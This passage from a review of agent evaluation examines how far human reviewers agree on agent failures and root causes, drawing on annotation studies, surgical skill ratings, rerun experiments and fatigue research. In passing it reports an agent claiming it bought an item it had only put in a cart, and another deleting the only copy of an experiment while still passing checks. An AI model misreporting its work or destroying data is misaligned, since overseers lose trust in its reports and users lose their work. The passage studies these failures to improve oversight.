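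The students then classified the 331 errors that had not caused the failure as repaired, persistent or dormant. An error was dormant if the agent never fixed it but nothing later depended on it, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the count. Agreement was lower here, with a kappa of 0.378, or roughly 68% raw agreement. The paper reports that 62% of these errors were repaired, 31% persisted and 7% were dormant. Under its stated rule, a label was kept only if all three students agreed on it. The percentages need some caution, because the three groups add up to all 331 errors, which is impossible under that rule with a kappa so low.

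Reviewers who can't agree on whether an error was repaired will also have trouble agreeing on the root cause, which is the first unrepaired error.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used more experienced people and found more disagreement. The researchers hired three specialists, with between five and more than ten years in AI, who judged whether each step of 289 runs was failure-inducing. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked as failure-inducing, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one specialist marked a step, there was about a 48% chance that a given colleague had marked it too.

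The instructions probably explain some of this. In and colleagues gave the specialists no guidance on how the agents should have worked, because they wanted independent views. They also let each specialist mark as many steps as they saw fit, so one may have marked every step that carried an error forward while another marked only the step where the error began.

### Which step caused the failure

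The annotation study by Zhang and colleagues gives the fullest account of human agreement on root causes. For each failed run, 22 students identified the root-cause step and the role responsible for it, such as the planner, the accommodation agent or the verifier. Each student worked alone from the task, the complete log and the official verdict, with machine-written summaries as a guide to the log. They had to give a written reason for each label, citing the original record.

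After a calibration round on 100 runs, the students labelled another 1,041. Of these, 747 had one labeller, 286 had two and eight had three. The 294 runs with more than one labeller give 310 pairs of labels to compare. The two students blamed the same role in 66.1% of pairs and named the same step in 40.3%.

| Pairs of labels | Number | Same step | 1–5 steps apart | 6–20 apart | More than 20 apart |
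|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 310 | 40.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 38.1% |
| Same role blamed | 205 | 59.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| Different roles blamed | 105 | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 64.8% |
| Calibration round | 296 | 24.7% | 13.2% | 15.5% | 46.6% |

When two students named different steps, the steps were usually far apart. Of the 185 such pairs, only 31 were within five steps of each other, and 118 were more than 20 apart. Scoring rules that allow an error of a few steps therefore remove only a small part of the disagreement.

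Some of the agreement on roles is due to chance, because reviewers assign most of the blame to a few roles. If the runs with several labels resemble the rest of the dataset, chance alone would produce about 30% agreement, and the kappa for roles would be around 0.5. Chance accounts for almost none of the agreement on the exact step.

In four pairs, students agreed on the step but disagreed on the role. Step 133 of one run is logged under the terminal, but the terminal was only relaying an agent's report that its work was done. The agent had left out a required configuration file, so the final label for the role is the agent.

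Agreement was lower in the calibration round, at 53.7% for the role and 24.7% for the step. Zhang and colleagues used that round to improve how the students searched the logs and recorded their evidence, without changing the definition of a root cause. The higher agreement in the later round suggests that practice and a better search method help, although the two rounds used different runs and the second set may have been easier.

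When students disagreed, two experts decided by comparing the students' written reasons with the original log. The team then checked every run again and removed 60 of the 1,200, because the cause remained ambiguous, the label was invalid or the evidence was too weak. For most runs, though, the published label started with one student. Since a second student would often have named another step, those labels depend heavily on the final check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't show whether another pair of experts would reach the same answers.

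The researchers also tested whether this disagreement changes the ranking of automatic methods. On the 294 runs with several labels, they replaced each final label with a randomly chosen student's label and repeated this 10,000 times. The best of the six methods ranked first every time. It matched the students' labels on 23.5% of runs on average, while two students agreed with each other on 40.3%. Unreliable labels can evidently still separate methods whose accuracy differs enough. For a method, 40.3% is also a more realistic target than 100%, at least when a single student supplied the label.

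### Why other studies report higher agreement

Most other studies that ask about a root cause or a first mistake report much better agreement than this:

- In *CUADebug* (2026), six trained researchers labelled failed computer-use runs after a briefing on how to tell a visible symptom from its earliest cause.
- For *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators looked for the earliest decisive error in coding runs.
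- In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators marked the decision that set off a chain of errors, and a second person labelled a random 15% of the runs.
- *Failure as a Process* (2026) had two annotators label each of 1,184 failed coding runs, starting from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6.
- Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, gave the same 30 failed coding runs to a person with a software-engineering background and to Claude Opus 5.5.

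Some of these studies report kappa and others report the percentage of exact matches, but the two are nearly the same for this question because chance agreement is low. In Qi and colleagues' coding runs, for instance, pairwise agreement is 66.7% and kappa is 0.67.

| Source | Agreement on the step | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 91.2% | About 29 steps per run |
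| *CUADebug* | 85.8% | Six people with a shared briefing |
| *Failure as a Process* | Kappa 0.78–0.94 across several labels | Both annotators saw the model's draft |
| *TrajAudit* | Kappa 0.78 | About 52 steps per run |
| Rahman and colleagues | Kappa 0.73 | First mistake; coarse steps |
| *CodeTracer* | Kappa 0.73 | Random 15% of runs |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | 66.7% | About 120 steps per run; 24 disputed runs left out |
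| Shen and colleagues | 50% | One person and one model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40.3% | About 156 steps per run; teams of agents |

Several of the conditions in the last column probably raise agreement. Two people who start from the same draft may agree because of the draft rather than because of what happened in the run. Coarse steps also raise agreement. If one annotator points to a thought and another points to the action that follows it, they still match under Rahman and colleagues' way of counting steps, but they may not under Zhang and colleagues'.

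The runs differ too. Sixty percent of Zhang and colleagues' runs come from travel planning, where a manager, a verifier and several specialists pass instructions and results to one another. An error can pass through several of these hand-offs, and an annotator could plausibly blame the sender or the receiver at each one. The written rules include the one about faulty instructions and another that a verifier's failure to notice an existing error is never the root cause. Even with these rules, the students blamed different roles in about a third of pairs.

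### Whether longer runs lower agreement

In Qi and colleagues' main dataset, TrajErrBench, annotators appear to agree on where agent runs go wrong. Three annotators looked for each run's critical error, the earliest mistake responsible for its failure. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for 400 customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for 86 coding runs averaging 120 steps.

The coding runs were longer than the customer-service runs, and they also involved a different kind of task. The customer-service agents handled airline and retail requests under written policies, such as a rule that all flights in a reservation must be in the same cabin class. Annotators received a list of the database conditions that the agent had failed to meet, which often points fairly directly to the wrong action. For the coding runs, they received details of the failing tests, but tracing a failure back to the decision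 that caused it takes some understanding of the code. The difference in agreement could come from the type of task, the length or both. In both groups, annotators had also seen three models' suggested answers.

The agreement figure for coding also leaves out the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs but, as they disclose, dropped 24 because the three annotators each named a different step, leaving no majority label. In every remaining run, at least two annotators named the same step, so at least one of the three possible pairs matched. The exclusion therefore guaranteed pairwise agreement of at least 33%.

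It is easy to put the dropped runs back, because none of their pairs match:

pairwise agreement = (86 × 66.7% + 24 × 0%) / 110 = 52%

Half of the 86 runs must have been unanimous and half split two to one, since every run had a majority and pairwise agreement was 66.7%. Of the original 110 runs, then, about 39% were unanimous, 39% had a two-to-one majority and 22% had no agreement at all.

With the dropped runs included, the figures for the two groups are 91% and 52%, so excluding those runs hides part of the difference. Even the full difference doesn't show that length is responsible. A fair test would give the same annotators short and long runs of the same kind of task and count every dispute. One reason to expect length to matter is that longer runs in Qi and colleagues' pilot contained more errors, so annotators had more candidates to choose from.

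Annotators who agree on which step was wrong may still disagree about what was wrong with it. Qi and colleagues had annotators label whether each critical error contradicted the task, the earlier history or something else in the same step. In the customer-service runs, kappa was 0.41 for this label, compared with 0.91 for the step. In the coding runs, kappa for the label was 0.38. A developer who wants to fix the agent needs to know what kind of mistake it made as well as where, and these results suggest that a single reviewer's judgment of the kind of mistake is not very dependable.

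### Why reviewers disagree

Many failed runs have several defensible causes. One example, from In and colleagues, is a team of agents that one analyst expects to start with a web search, while another is happy for it to start by writing code. The analysts blame different steps because they have different ideas of how a competent team would have worked. A single cause is also less obvious when a run contains many errors. Deshpande and colleagues found 5.7 errors per run, and Qi and colleagues, using a stricter procedure, found 7.6.

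Two careful readers could choose different steps as the root cause of the failure in the travel plan with the misread room prices. In a single output, the accommodation agent made the same mistake for five properties, in steps 73 to 77. The published root cause is step 73 because it is the earliest. But the itinerary used the room from step 74, so a reviewer who traced the final plan backwards would probably stop at that step. The official grader had failed the plan for breaches of common sense and never ran the budget test, so a reviewer who started from that verdict might look for a different error.

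Reviewers also disagree because identifying a root cause requires judging what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Qi and colleagues define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, provided that the rest of the run went correctly. More than one error can meet this definition. In the museum run, the agent could have succeeded by reading the bills properly at step 4 or by looking at the row labels again at step 9. The rule of choosing the earliest error settles this case, but only for reviewers who noticed both opportunities.

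Shen and colleagues replace the imagined continuation with real ones. They restart the agent many times from different points in a failed run and measure how often it succeeds. If V(t) is the agent's chance of success when it continues from step t, then

loss at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

On a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at zero, so the losses add up to that success rate. Suppose an agent normally solves a task 60% of the time. In one failed run, its chances fall to 40% after a hasty diagnosis, to 25% after it edits the wrong file, to 10% after it misreads a test, and then to zero. The largest loss is 20 points, a third of the total. Three reviewers could each name a different one of these steps, and each would have named a step that hurt the agent's chances.

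Shen and colleagues call a failure "erosion" if no single drop accounts for half of the loss, and a "cliff" otherwise. They measured 47 failed coding runs this way, with an average of 331 restarts each, and had four AI judges name the first mistake in each run. About two thirds of the steps the judges named were in erosion runs. If that proportion is typical, naming a single root cause often oversimplifies the failure, at least for coding agents of this kind.

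Some runs may have no root cause in this sense. The agent in this study failed 28 of its 150 tasks on all eight attempts. If an agent has almost no chance of solving a task from the start, no step can lower that chance much. The human annotator could answer that a run contained no mistake, and did so for 7 of the 30 failed runs, while Claude did so for 11. Some disagreement between reviewers who must name a step in every failed run may come from having to guess.

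*TrajAudit* uses a check that takes less work. After labelling a step, the annotators wrote a corrected version of it without looking at the reference solution, then let the agent continue from there. The paper acknowledges that the agent's success doesn't show that the labelled step was the only cause, since correcting a later step might also have worked.

Reviewers also need knowledge that the trajectory may not contain. In the travel run, the search results didn't show whether the prices were per night. The benchmark's rules define them as nightly rates, and only a reviewer who knows this can see that the flights and the room came to $1,230, over the $1,200 budget for the whole trip. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule will find the agent's reading reasonable and blame something else. Qi and colleagues don't allow students to fill in steps from outside knowledge, which should make them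 more consistent but could also stop a knowledgeable student from marking a real error. Experts can still disagree, as In and colleagues' three specialists did.

Finally, reviewers miss things. If two students name steps 60 apart, one of them may have missed the earlier error or the later step that repaired it. The improvement after Zhang and colleagues' calibration round is some evidence for this, because the students had learned to search better while the definition stayed the same. A researcher can't tell an oversight from a difference of opinion by the labels alone, but could show each reviewer the other's reasons and ask for a second answer. Reviewers who had overlooked something should mostly change their answers, and the rest should mostly keep theirs.

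### One valid answer or several

In and colleagues argue that benchmarks should accept several answers about which steps in a run were problems. They rank the steps of each run by the share of three specialists who marked them as problems. A developer would first fix the steps that all three marked, and treat the others as problems only under some views of how the agents should have worked. They score a model by how highly it ranks the steps that more specialists marked. On the longer runs, the best model scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look incapable by counting reasonable answers as wrong.

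That is probably true of some answers, but we can't tell from the scores how many. A ranking score gives partial credit for a step that is one position off, while the older benchmarks give none, so a model could score much higher on the new measure without being any better at finding causes.

A larger problem is that the ranking treats oversights and minority views alike. More than half of the marked steps were marked by only one of the three specialists. Some of those specialists will have seen something the other two missed, and others will have misread the log. In and colleagues asked for a written reason and a better action for every marked step, so another reader could check which marks are right, but the single-vote steps aren't worth much until someone does.

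Some of the reasons for requiring a single answer are practical. A developer has to start repairing the agent somewhere, and an automatic judge is easier to score against one label. Requiring one answer also makes somebody look at each disagreement, which reveals oversights. Zhang and colleagues kept a label for 95% of their runs after expert review. This suggests that most disputes did have a better answer, although the experts may have settled some by preference.

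Researchers can make a single answer more reliable by asking an easier question. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) studies models' written solutions to physics problems, which are simpler than agent runs because they involve no tools. The researchers asked annotators for the first false step instead of the step most responsible for the wrong answer, reasoning that people judge causal importance less reliably. After a pilot, they dropped two labels on which annotators did not agree well enough. Even so, the researchers had to settle the label themselves for 42 of 237 solutions.

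Finding an agent's first error is easier than finding the error that caused the failure, but it can be less useful. If the figures from Qi and colleagues' pilot are roughly right, agents repair most of the errors that don't cause the failure. The first error in a long run may well be one of these, and fixing it would not prevent the failure. Rahman and colleagues' narrower definition of an error avoids part of this problem, but it again requires reviewers to judge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

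Requiring a single answer also changes which runs end up in a dataset. Zhang and colleagues removed 5% of their runs, though not all because of ambiguity, and Qi and colleagues removed 22% of their coding runs. The remaining runs are clearer than those developers see at work, so both people and models will look more reliable than they are.

A dataset can avoid most of these problems if each reviewer follows a strict rule to give one answer and a reason for it, and the researchers publish every answer with the final label. Zhang and colleagues could test their ranking against the students' disagreements only because they had kept the individual labels. For each of the 24 coding runs that Qi and colleagues dropped, such a record would list three candidate steps and the argument for each. A developer could then restart the agent from all three to see which correction helps.

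## Whether reviewers who agree are right

Two reviewers can agree on nearly every run and still be wrong about many of them, because people with the same training and habits tend to miss the same things. Validity is how far a score reflects what the reviewers set out to judge. To test it, researchers need to compare the scores with something other than another reviewer's opinion. Researchers in surgery have mostly used patients' complications, while those studying agents have used programmed checks and reruns of the agent from the middle of a failed run.

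### Agreeing on the wrong verdict

Suppose two reviewers grade 100 runs, of which 60 succeeded. Another 20 failed visibly, with a crash or an unfinished task. The last 20 ended in a confident wrong answer, like the museum run. Both reviewers look mainly at how each run ends, so they grade the first 80 correctly. Each happens to catch two of the last 20 failures, but not the same two.

The two reviewers agree on 96 of the 100 runs. Each passes 78, so chance agreement is 66% and kappa is 0.88. Yet each reviewer gives the wrong verdict on 18 runs. They both pass 76 runs, including 16 in which the agent had actually failed.

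Disagreement between reviewers is more informative than agreement, because when two people give opposite verdicts on a run, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their rate of disagreement. In this example the minimum is 2%, and the true rate is 18%. The minimum is more useful for root causes, where people disagree a lot. Pairs of students in Zhang and colleagues' study named the same step about 40% of the time. If every run has exactly one right answer, those students were right at most 70% of the time on average, and they could have been right much less often.

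### Surgical ratings and what happened to the patients

*Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) is the best-known test of surgeons' ratings. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation that reroutes food past most of the stomach. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know whose operation they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5 on several aspects of technique. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then compared these ratings with complication rates in a registry of 10,343 patients, after adjusting for the patients' risks.

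Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications in 14.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. They also died more often and needed more second operations. But each quarter contained only five surgeons, so the evidence is weaker than it might seem from the study's 10,343 patients. Low-rated surgeons may also have worked with weaker teams. Birkmeyer and colleagues called the findings preliminary.

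Two follow-ups compared ratings of 20 surgeons' bypass videos with other outcomes. In 2016, *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* looked at how patients were doing a year later. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* looked at complications after a different operation, the sleeve gastrectomy, in which the surgeon removes most of the stomach. Neither found that better-rated surgeons had better results:

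| Outcome | Highest-rated quarter | Lowest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications after bypass | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Deaths after bypass | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Excess weight lost a year after bypass | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Diabetes resolved a year after bypass | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| Complications after sleeve gastrectomy | 5.7% | 5.5% |

The weight-loss result does little to undermine the ratings, since a patient's weight after a year probably depends more on the patient than on the surgeon's technique. The sleeve result is a bigger problem, because ratings that captured a surgeon's general skill should also have predicted outcomes for a similar operation on the same organ. The ratings may be valid only for the operation that the reviewers watched. Similarly, a high score for an agent's coding runs may be weak evidence of how well it books travel.

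A letter to the journal, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), had also questioned whether the finding would hold for operations that surgeons perform in different ways, since gastric bypass follows a fairly standard technique. Later studies of other operations have mostly supported the original result. In *Nationwide Association of Surgical Performance of Minimally Invasive Esophagectomy With Patient Outcomes* (2024), seven experts scored videos of gullet removals from 15 Dutch hospitals. When the surgeon scored well on rejoining the digestive tract, the join leaked in 4.6% of patients, compared with 17.7% for lower scores. This is stronger evidence than a link between general skill and general complications, because the score and the leak concern the same step.

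*Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) pooled seven studies covering 17,932 operations. Better skill ratings were associated with lower odds of a complication (odds ratio 0.37, 95% interval 0.21 to 0.66), and no study found that more skilful surgeons had worse outcomes. But the links with deaths, leaks, infections and readmissions were not statistically significant, and patients from Birkmeyer and colleagues' study make up 58% of the total. The interval for bleeding, 0.65 to 0.68, is too narrow to believe. It rests on only two studies, and the pooling method can produce such intervals when two estimates happen to be almost equal.

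One of the seven studies followed 17 surgeons who removed part of the colon. *Evolution of the digital operating room* attributes over 25% of the complication rates in that study to variation in skill. That is a large share to explain with one video per surgeon, but other causes account for most of the rate.

### Why a valid average can be useless for one recording

The evidence above concerns surgeons' average results. A reviewer usually wants to judge the one operation they watched, and the evidence that reviewers can do this is much weaker. *Bariatric Surgeons Are Unable to Predict Complications Based on Surgical Video* (DuCoin, 2025) summarises a study in which specialist surgeons watched 25 sleeve gastrectomies and predicted what had happened to each patient. Thirteen patients had a complication. The surgeons correctly predicted whether a patient had one 47.3% of the time, whereas answering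 "complication" every time would have been right 52% of the time. They predicted more complications for surgeons with low skill scores, but those surgeons didn't have more in these 25 cases.

This is compatible with Birkmeyer and colleagues' result. Suppose a reviewer could tell without error which surgeons belonged to the top and bottom quarters, and predicted a complication for every operation by a bottom surgeon and for no others. If the two groups treated equally many patients, the bottom group would account for about 74% of the operations with complications, but the top group would account for only 53% of those without. On a set with equal numbers of operations with and without complications, the reviewer would be right about 63% of the time. Real reviewers can't identify the groups that well, and 25 videos are too few to reliably detect such a small advantage over guessing.

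The same could be true of quality scores for agents. Averaged over hundreds of runs, they might predict which of two agents writes code that breaks less often, even if a single score predicts almost nothing about whether a particular change will break.

Outcomes can be misleading too. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* (Wang, Wilder and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings of ten surgeons' skill with the results of their kidney operations. With each extra point on a five-point skill scale, the share of patients with cancer at the edge of the removed tissue fell by 8.2 percentage points. But the share whose kidney went without blood flow for over 30 minutes, normally a bad sign, rose by 9.4 points. The researchers suspect that the best surgeons were sent the hardest cases. They had already adjusted for tumour size and complexity, so if they are right,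 the adjustment was incomplete, which may have distorted the favourable results as well. Judging agents by what later happens to their work has the same problem if users give the hardest tasks to the agent they trust most.

### Expert grades and programmed checks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared programmed checks of agents' results with human grades on 1,302 trajectories of four language models doing tasks on websites. Six web-agent researchers graded the runs from the screenshots, the actions and the agents' stated reasoning. They could also open the websites' underlying data when the screenshots weren't enough, and they discussed unclear cases until they settled on a grade. On the one set of runs that a second person also graded, the two agreed on 89.3%.

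The experts passed 83.8% of the runs that the programs passed, but the programs passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts passed. For every 100 runs that the experts passed, the programs rejected about 44, and they passed about 11 others that the experts rejected. So in roughly four out of five disagreements, the program had rejected a run that the expert accepted.

The experts are correct by definition in these percentages, so finding out who was wrong requires looking at the runs. One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the program wrongly failed it for giving more than the park's name. This was the same kind of mistake as rejecting 96.12 on CORE-Bench.

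Such mistakes don't affect all agents equally, since some models answer in bare phrases and others in sentences. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common websites, the programs ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o (29.5% vs. 25.6% success), but the experts ranked GPT-4o higher (42.3% vs. 33.3%). A developer using the same checks to choose between newer models could still pick the wrong one.

People make the opposite mistake when they believe what an agent writes about its own work. In another of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart, said it had done so, and stopped without placing the order. An AI judge passed the run, and a hurried person might well do the same, but a program that checked the shop's database for an order would fail it.

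Programs also pass runs that they should fail, because they check only what somebody thought to check. For example, the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment still got a pass, though a person reading the log would have had a good chance of noticing the deletion. How often a program's passes are correct also varies a lot between sets of tasks. Experts confirmed every pass on one set of office-software tasks, but only a quarter of the passes on a set of questions about the open web, though that set has just 33 tasks.

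On this evidence, a check that compares text is more likely to be wrong when it fails a run than when it passes one, and a human grade is less trustworthy when it is based on the agent's closing message. A developer can use both methods and have a specialist read the runs where they disagree. The specialist should also read a random sample of the runs that both pass.

### Rerunning an agent to test an error label

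No simple check can confirm which step caused a failure. The restarts that Shen and colleagues used to tell cliffs from erosion can also test whether a label points to the step where the agent lost its chance. The procedure works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each of 150 coding tasks eight times. The researchers take failed runs from tasks that it solved two to six times, because only there could the run have gone either way. There were 21 such tasks.
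2. They replay the commands from a failed run in a fresh copy of its environment, and check that the outputs and changed files match the record. They couldn't rebuild about a quarter of the runs exactly, and dropped them.
3. They restart the agent from the beginning, from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. At each point it continues eight times with the steps it has left, and the software project's own tests grade the results.
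4. Where the success rate falls by at least 25 percentage points between two neighbouring points, they restart from steps in between to narrow down the fall. They then raise the number of continuations on either side of the largest one to 32.
5. They look for the point of no return, the earliest step from which they can be 95% confident that the agent's chance is below 15% and stays there.
6. They take the steps that AI judges had labelled as the first mistake, and run at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each one.

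In one run, the agent searched the code at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of it. When the run was continued from before that step, 9 of 32 attempts succeeded, and when it was continued from after the step, none did. Three of the four AI judges put the first mistake at step 17, and the fourth put it at step 49. In another run, all four judges agreed that there was no mistake. Yet the agent never succeeded when it continued from step 19, while seven of eight fresh attempts at the task did. The step that caused the failure may have looked reasonable in the log, but the judges' agreement did not help to find it.

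The researchers gave the human annotator 30 failed runs mixed with 10 successful ones. The annotator didn't know which were which and didn't see the measurements or the AI judges' answers. The annotator marked a mistake in only one of the successful runs, while two of the AI judges marked mistakes in eight.

The reader did much worse at finding where the failed runs went wrong. Only two of the 23 steps that the reader marked in those runs coincided with the largest fall in the chance of success. Three came before that fall, eight came between it and the point of no return, and ten came after the point of no return. The researchers measured the chance of success before and after ten of the marked steps, and at five of those it did not fall.

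Measurement error probably explains some of these misses. If a step really cuts the agent's chance of success from 55% to 45%, comparing 16 continuations with 16 others will show no fall about a third of the time. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time. The ten labels after the point of no return are better evidence that the reader was late, because by then the agent had little chance of success left to lose. The reader still did better than guessing. On average, 14% of a run's total loss lay within one step of the reader's answer, compared with 4% for a random step.

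A step can also be wrong without greatly lowering the agent's chance of success. Suppose the museum agent misreads two-month bills in nine runs out of ten. Its chance of success before step 4 is then only about 10%, so the misreading can lower it by no more than about 10 points. A reviewer who blames step 4 is still right, and a developer could fix the agent by telling it to read the row labels. The restarts measure whether trying again from a given point would help, which is the information needed for software to decide whether to abandon a run. To learn whether fixing the step would help, somebody has to correct it and let the agent continue, as the annotators for *TrajAudit* did.

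The human results also come from a single reader, so they don't show how people in general would do. Another reader might have marked the early searches that this one passed over, or marked mistakes in half the successful runs. Even this reader's own rates are uncertain, because the samples are small. Five out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%, and one out of ten with a rate from 2% to 40%. The reader also had a harder job than most reviewers, who usually know that the run failed and can look at the failing test.

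### What can serve as the truth

The standard has to fit the question:

| Question | Possible standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task succeed? | Tests, or a check of the final state | Rejects valid answers and misses damage that nobody thought to test for |
| How good was the work? | Later consequences, over many runs | Slow, and depends on how hard the tasks were |
| Which steps were wrong? | Planted errors | Real errors may be harder to spot |
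| Which step caused the failure? | Reruns with the suspect step corrected | Needs an environment that somebody can reset |
| Any of these, when nothing else is available | Expert consensus | Experts can share a blind spot |

To plant an error, a researcher takes a run that succeeded, replaces one step with a plausible mistake, such as a misread label, and lets the agent continue. If the agent corrects the mistake, the researcher tries a different one. If the run fails, the researcher knows where it first went wrong without asking anyone, though the agent may have made more mistakes afterward.

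Researchers can also use planted errors to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, they are catching 60%. If they also find 30 errors that nobody planted, the runs probably contain about 30 / 0.6 = 50 such errors, so the reviewers missed about 20. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. They are probably easier, because the researcher had to think of them, so the reviewers likely missed more than 20.

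Later consequences are the natural standard for judging the quality of an agent's work. A company could record after a few months whether its engineers had kept, rewritten or removed an agent's code change. It would need to compare agents on tasks of similar difficulty, just as surgeons need to be compared on similarly difficult cases. Any link between these outcomes and reviewers' scores would probably appear in averages over many runs, not in single runs.

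Expert consensus is most useful when the experts can see something that the reviewers can't. Lù and colleagues' experts could look at the websites' data, which is a better reason to trust their grades than their agreement. For the museum run, one person who checks the heating bills is a better standard than ten who read only the final report. For a market report, there may be no further evidence to check. In that case, if the experts' first grades were split, a reviewer who sides with the minority may not be wrong.

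## Fatigue, skimming and drift in long reviews

"Fatigue" can describe three problems. A reviewer's attention may fall during a long trajectory, so that they look at an error without noticing it. Their standards may drift over a series of trajectories, so that they would score the same work differently on Friday than on Monday. Or they may skip material to save time and never see the error. No published experiment seems to have measured any of these in people reviewing agent trajectories. The best evidence comes from studies of people who read X-rays, mark exams and screen baggage.

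### How each problem would show up

| Problem | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Falling attention | Reviewers miss the same error more often when it comes late in a recording or session |
| Drift | Reviewers give the same recording a different score when it comes late in a series |
| Skipping | Review times barely rise with length, and reviewers miss errors inside long tool outputs wherever these occur |

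A rise in missed errors isn't enough to show that attention has fallen, because reviewers also miss more when they become reluctant to report anything. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. d′ measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong steps from sound ones, and c measures how reluctant they are to report a step as wrong.

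Suppose a reviewer starts by reporting 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of 2.1. An hour later they report only 65% of the wrong steps. If they now report 4% of the sound ones, d′ is still 2.1, and they have only become more reluctant to report steps. If they still report 10% of the sound ones, d′ has fallen to 1.7, and they have become worse at telling wrong steps from sound ones.

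### Attention during long sessions

Research on sustained attention began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended half-hour shifts. In later laboratory studies, performance declined most steeply when events came quickly and when observers had to compare what they saw with something they remembered.

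There is much less evidence from real workplaces. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) counted 608 studies of this decline, only four of them in real work. One was the wartime radar report. Another followed 16 radar operators and found no decline. In the third, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes, although performance fell over time when bags came quickly. The fourth covered 610,104 women in Norway's breast screening programme. Over the first 100 cases after a break, radiologists' cancer detection rate fell by about 5% and their false alarm rate fell by 19%.

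Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. Cancer detection did not fall significantly over a run of 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, which took most experts more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, and nearly all of that drop was in false alarms. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

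This result is close to the Norwegian one, though the researchers contrast the two. In the English data, each five extra cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. That compounds to a fall of about 4% over 100 cases, almost the same as in Norway. Over 200 cases the fall is about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The study is good evidence against a collapse in attention, but it doesn't rule out a modest decline.

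Much larger drops have appeared in laboratory experiments. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments with radiologists. When readers looked for lung nodules in 100 CT scans, the share of nodule cases they caught fell by 41 percentage points during the session. Their false alarms barely changed, so caution alone does not explain the drop. However, the software scrolled through the scans at a fixed speed, and the researchers used only a few case orders, so harder scans may have come late. Among readers of 100 chest X-rays, the share of cases caught fell by only 8 points. In sessions of 27 mammograms, the share of cancers caught rose by 15 points, perhaps because readers were still warming up.

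A whole working day may affect accuracy more than a single session does. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Their reports contained major discrepancies in 2% of cases in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. It also describes a study of 2.9 million examinations that found more major discrepancies late in shifts and on longer shifts. Neither study assigned shifts at random, so urgent or difficult cases late in the day could explain part of the difference.

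Like mammogram readers, trajectory reviewers set their own pace, and the evidence stays on the screen. But reading a mammogram takes a median of 36 seconds, whereas reviewing a trajectory can take more than half an hour. The English data describe attention across many short cases, and we can infer little from them about attention within one long case. A trajectory reviewer also has to remember earlier steps. In the museum run, they can catch the mistake at step 4 only if they recall the row labels from step 3. This dependence on memory is one of the conditions that made attention fall faster in the laboratory.

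Reviewers may also be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In simulated baggage searches, people missed a larger share of weapons when weapons were less common, because they came to expect nothing and gave up the search sooner. Reviewers who have just read ten runs without errors may likewise stop looking sooner on the eleventh.

The nearest evidence on code concerns how people check an agent's work, not how tired they are. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident in their work but missed defects that produced no visible failure. They missed them because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects, so rest would not have helped them much.

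### Standards that drift

The clearest test of drift comes from a medical school exam at Keele University in England. Students moved between ten-minute stations, and examiners scored them from 6 to 27 points. For *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (2022), Yeates, Moult and colleagues placed videos of earlier students among the live performances. About half of the examiners saw videos A and B early and C and D late, and the rest saw C and D early and A and B late.

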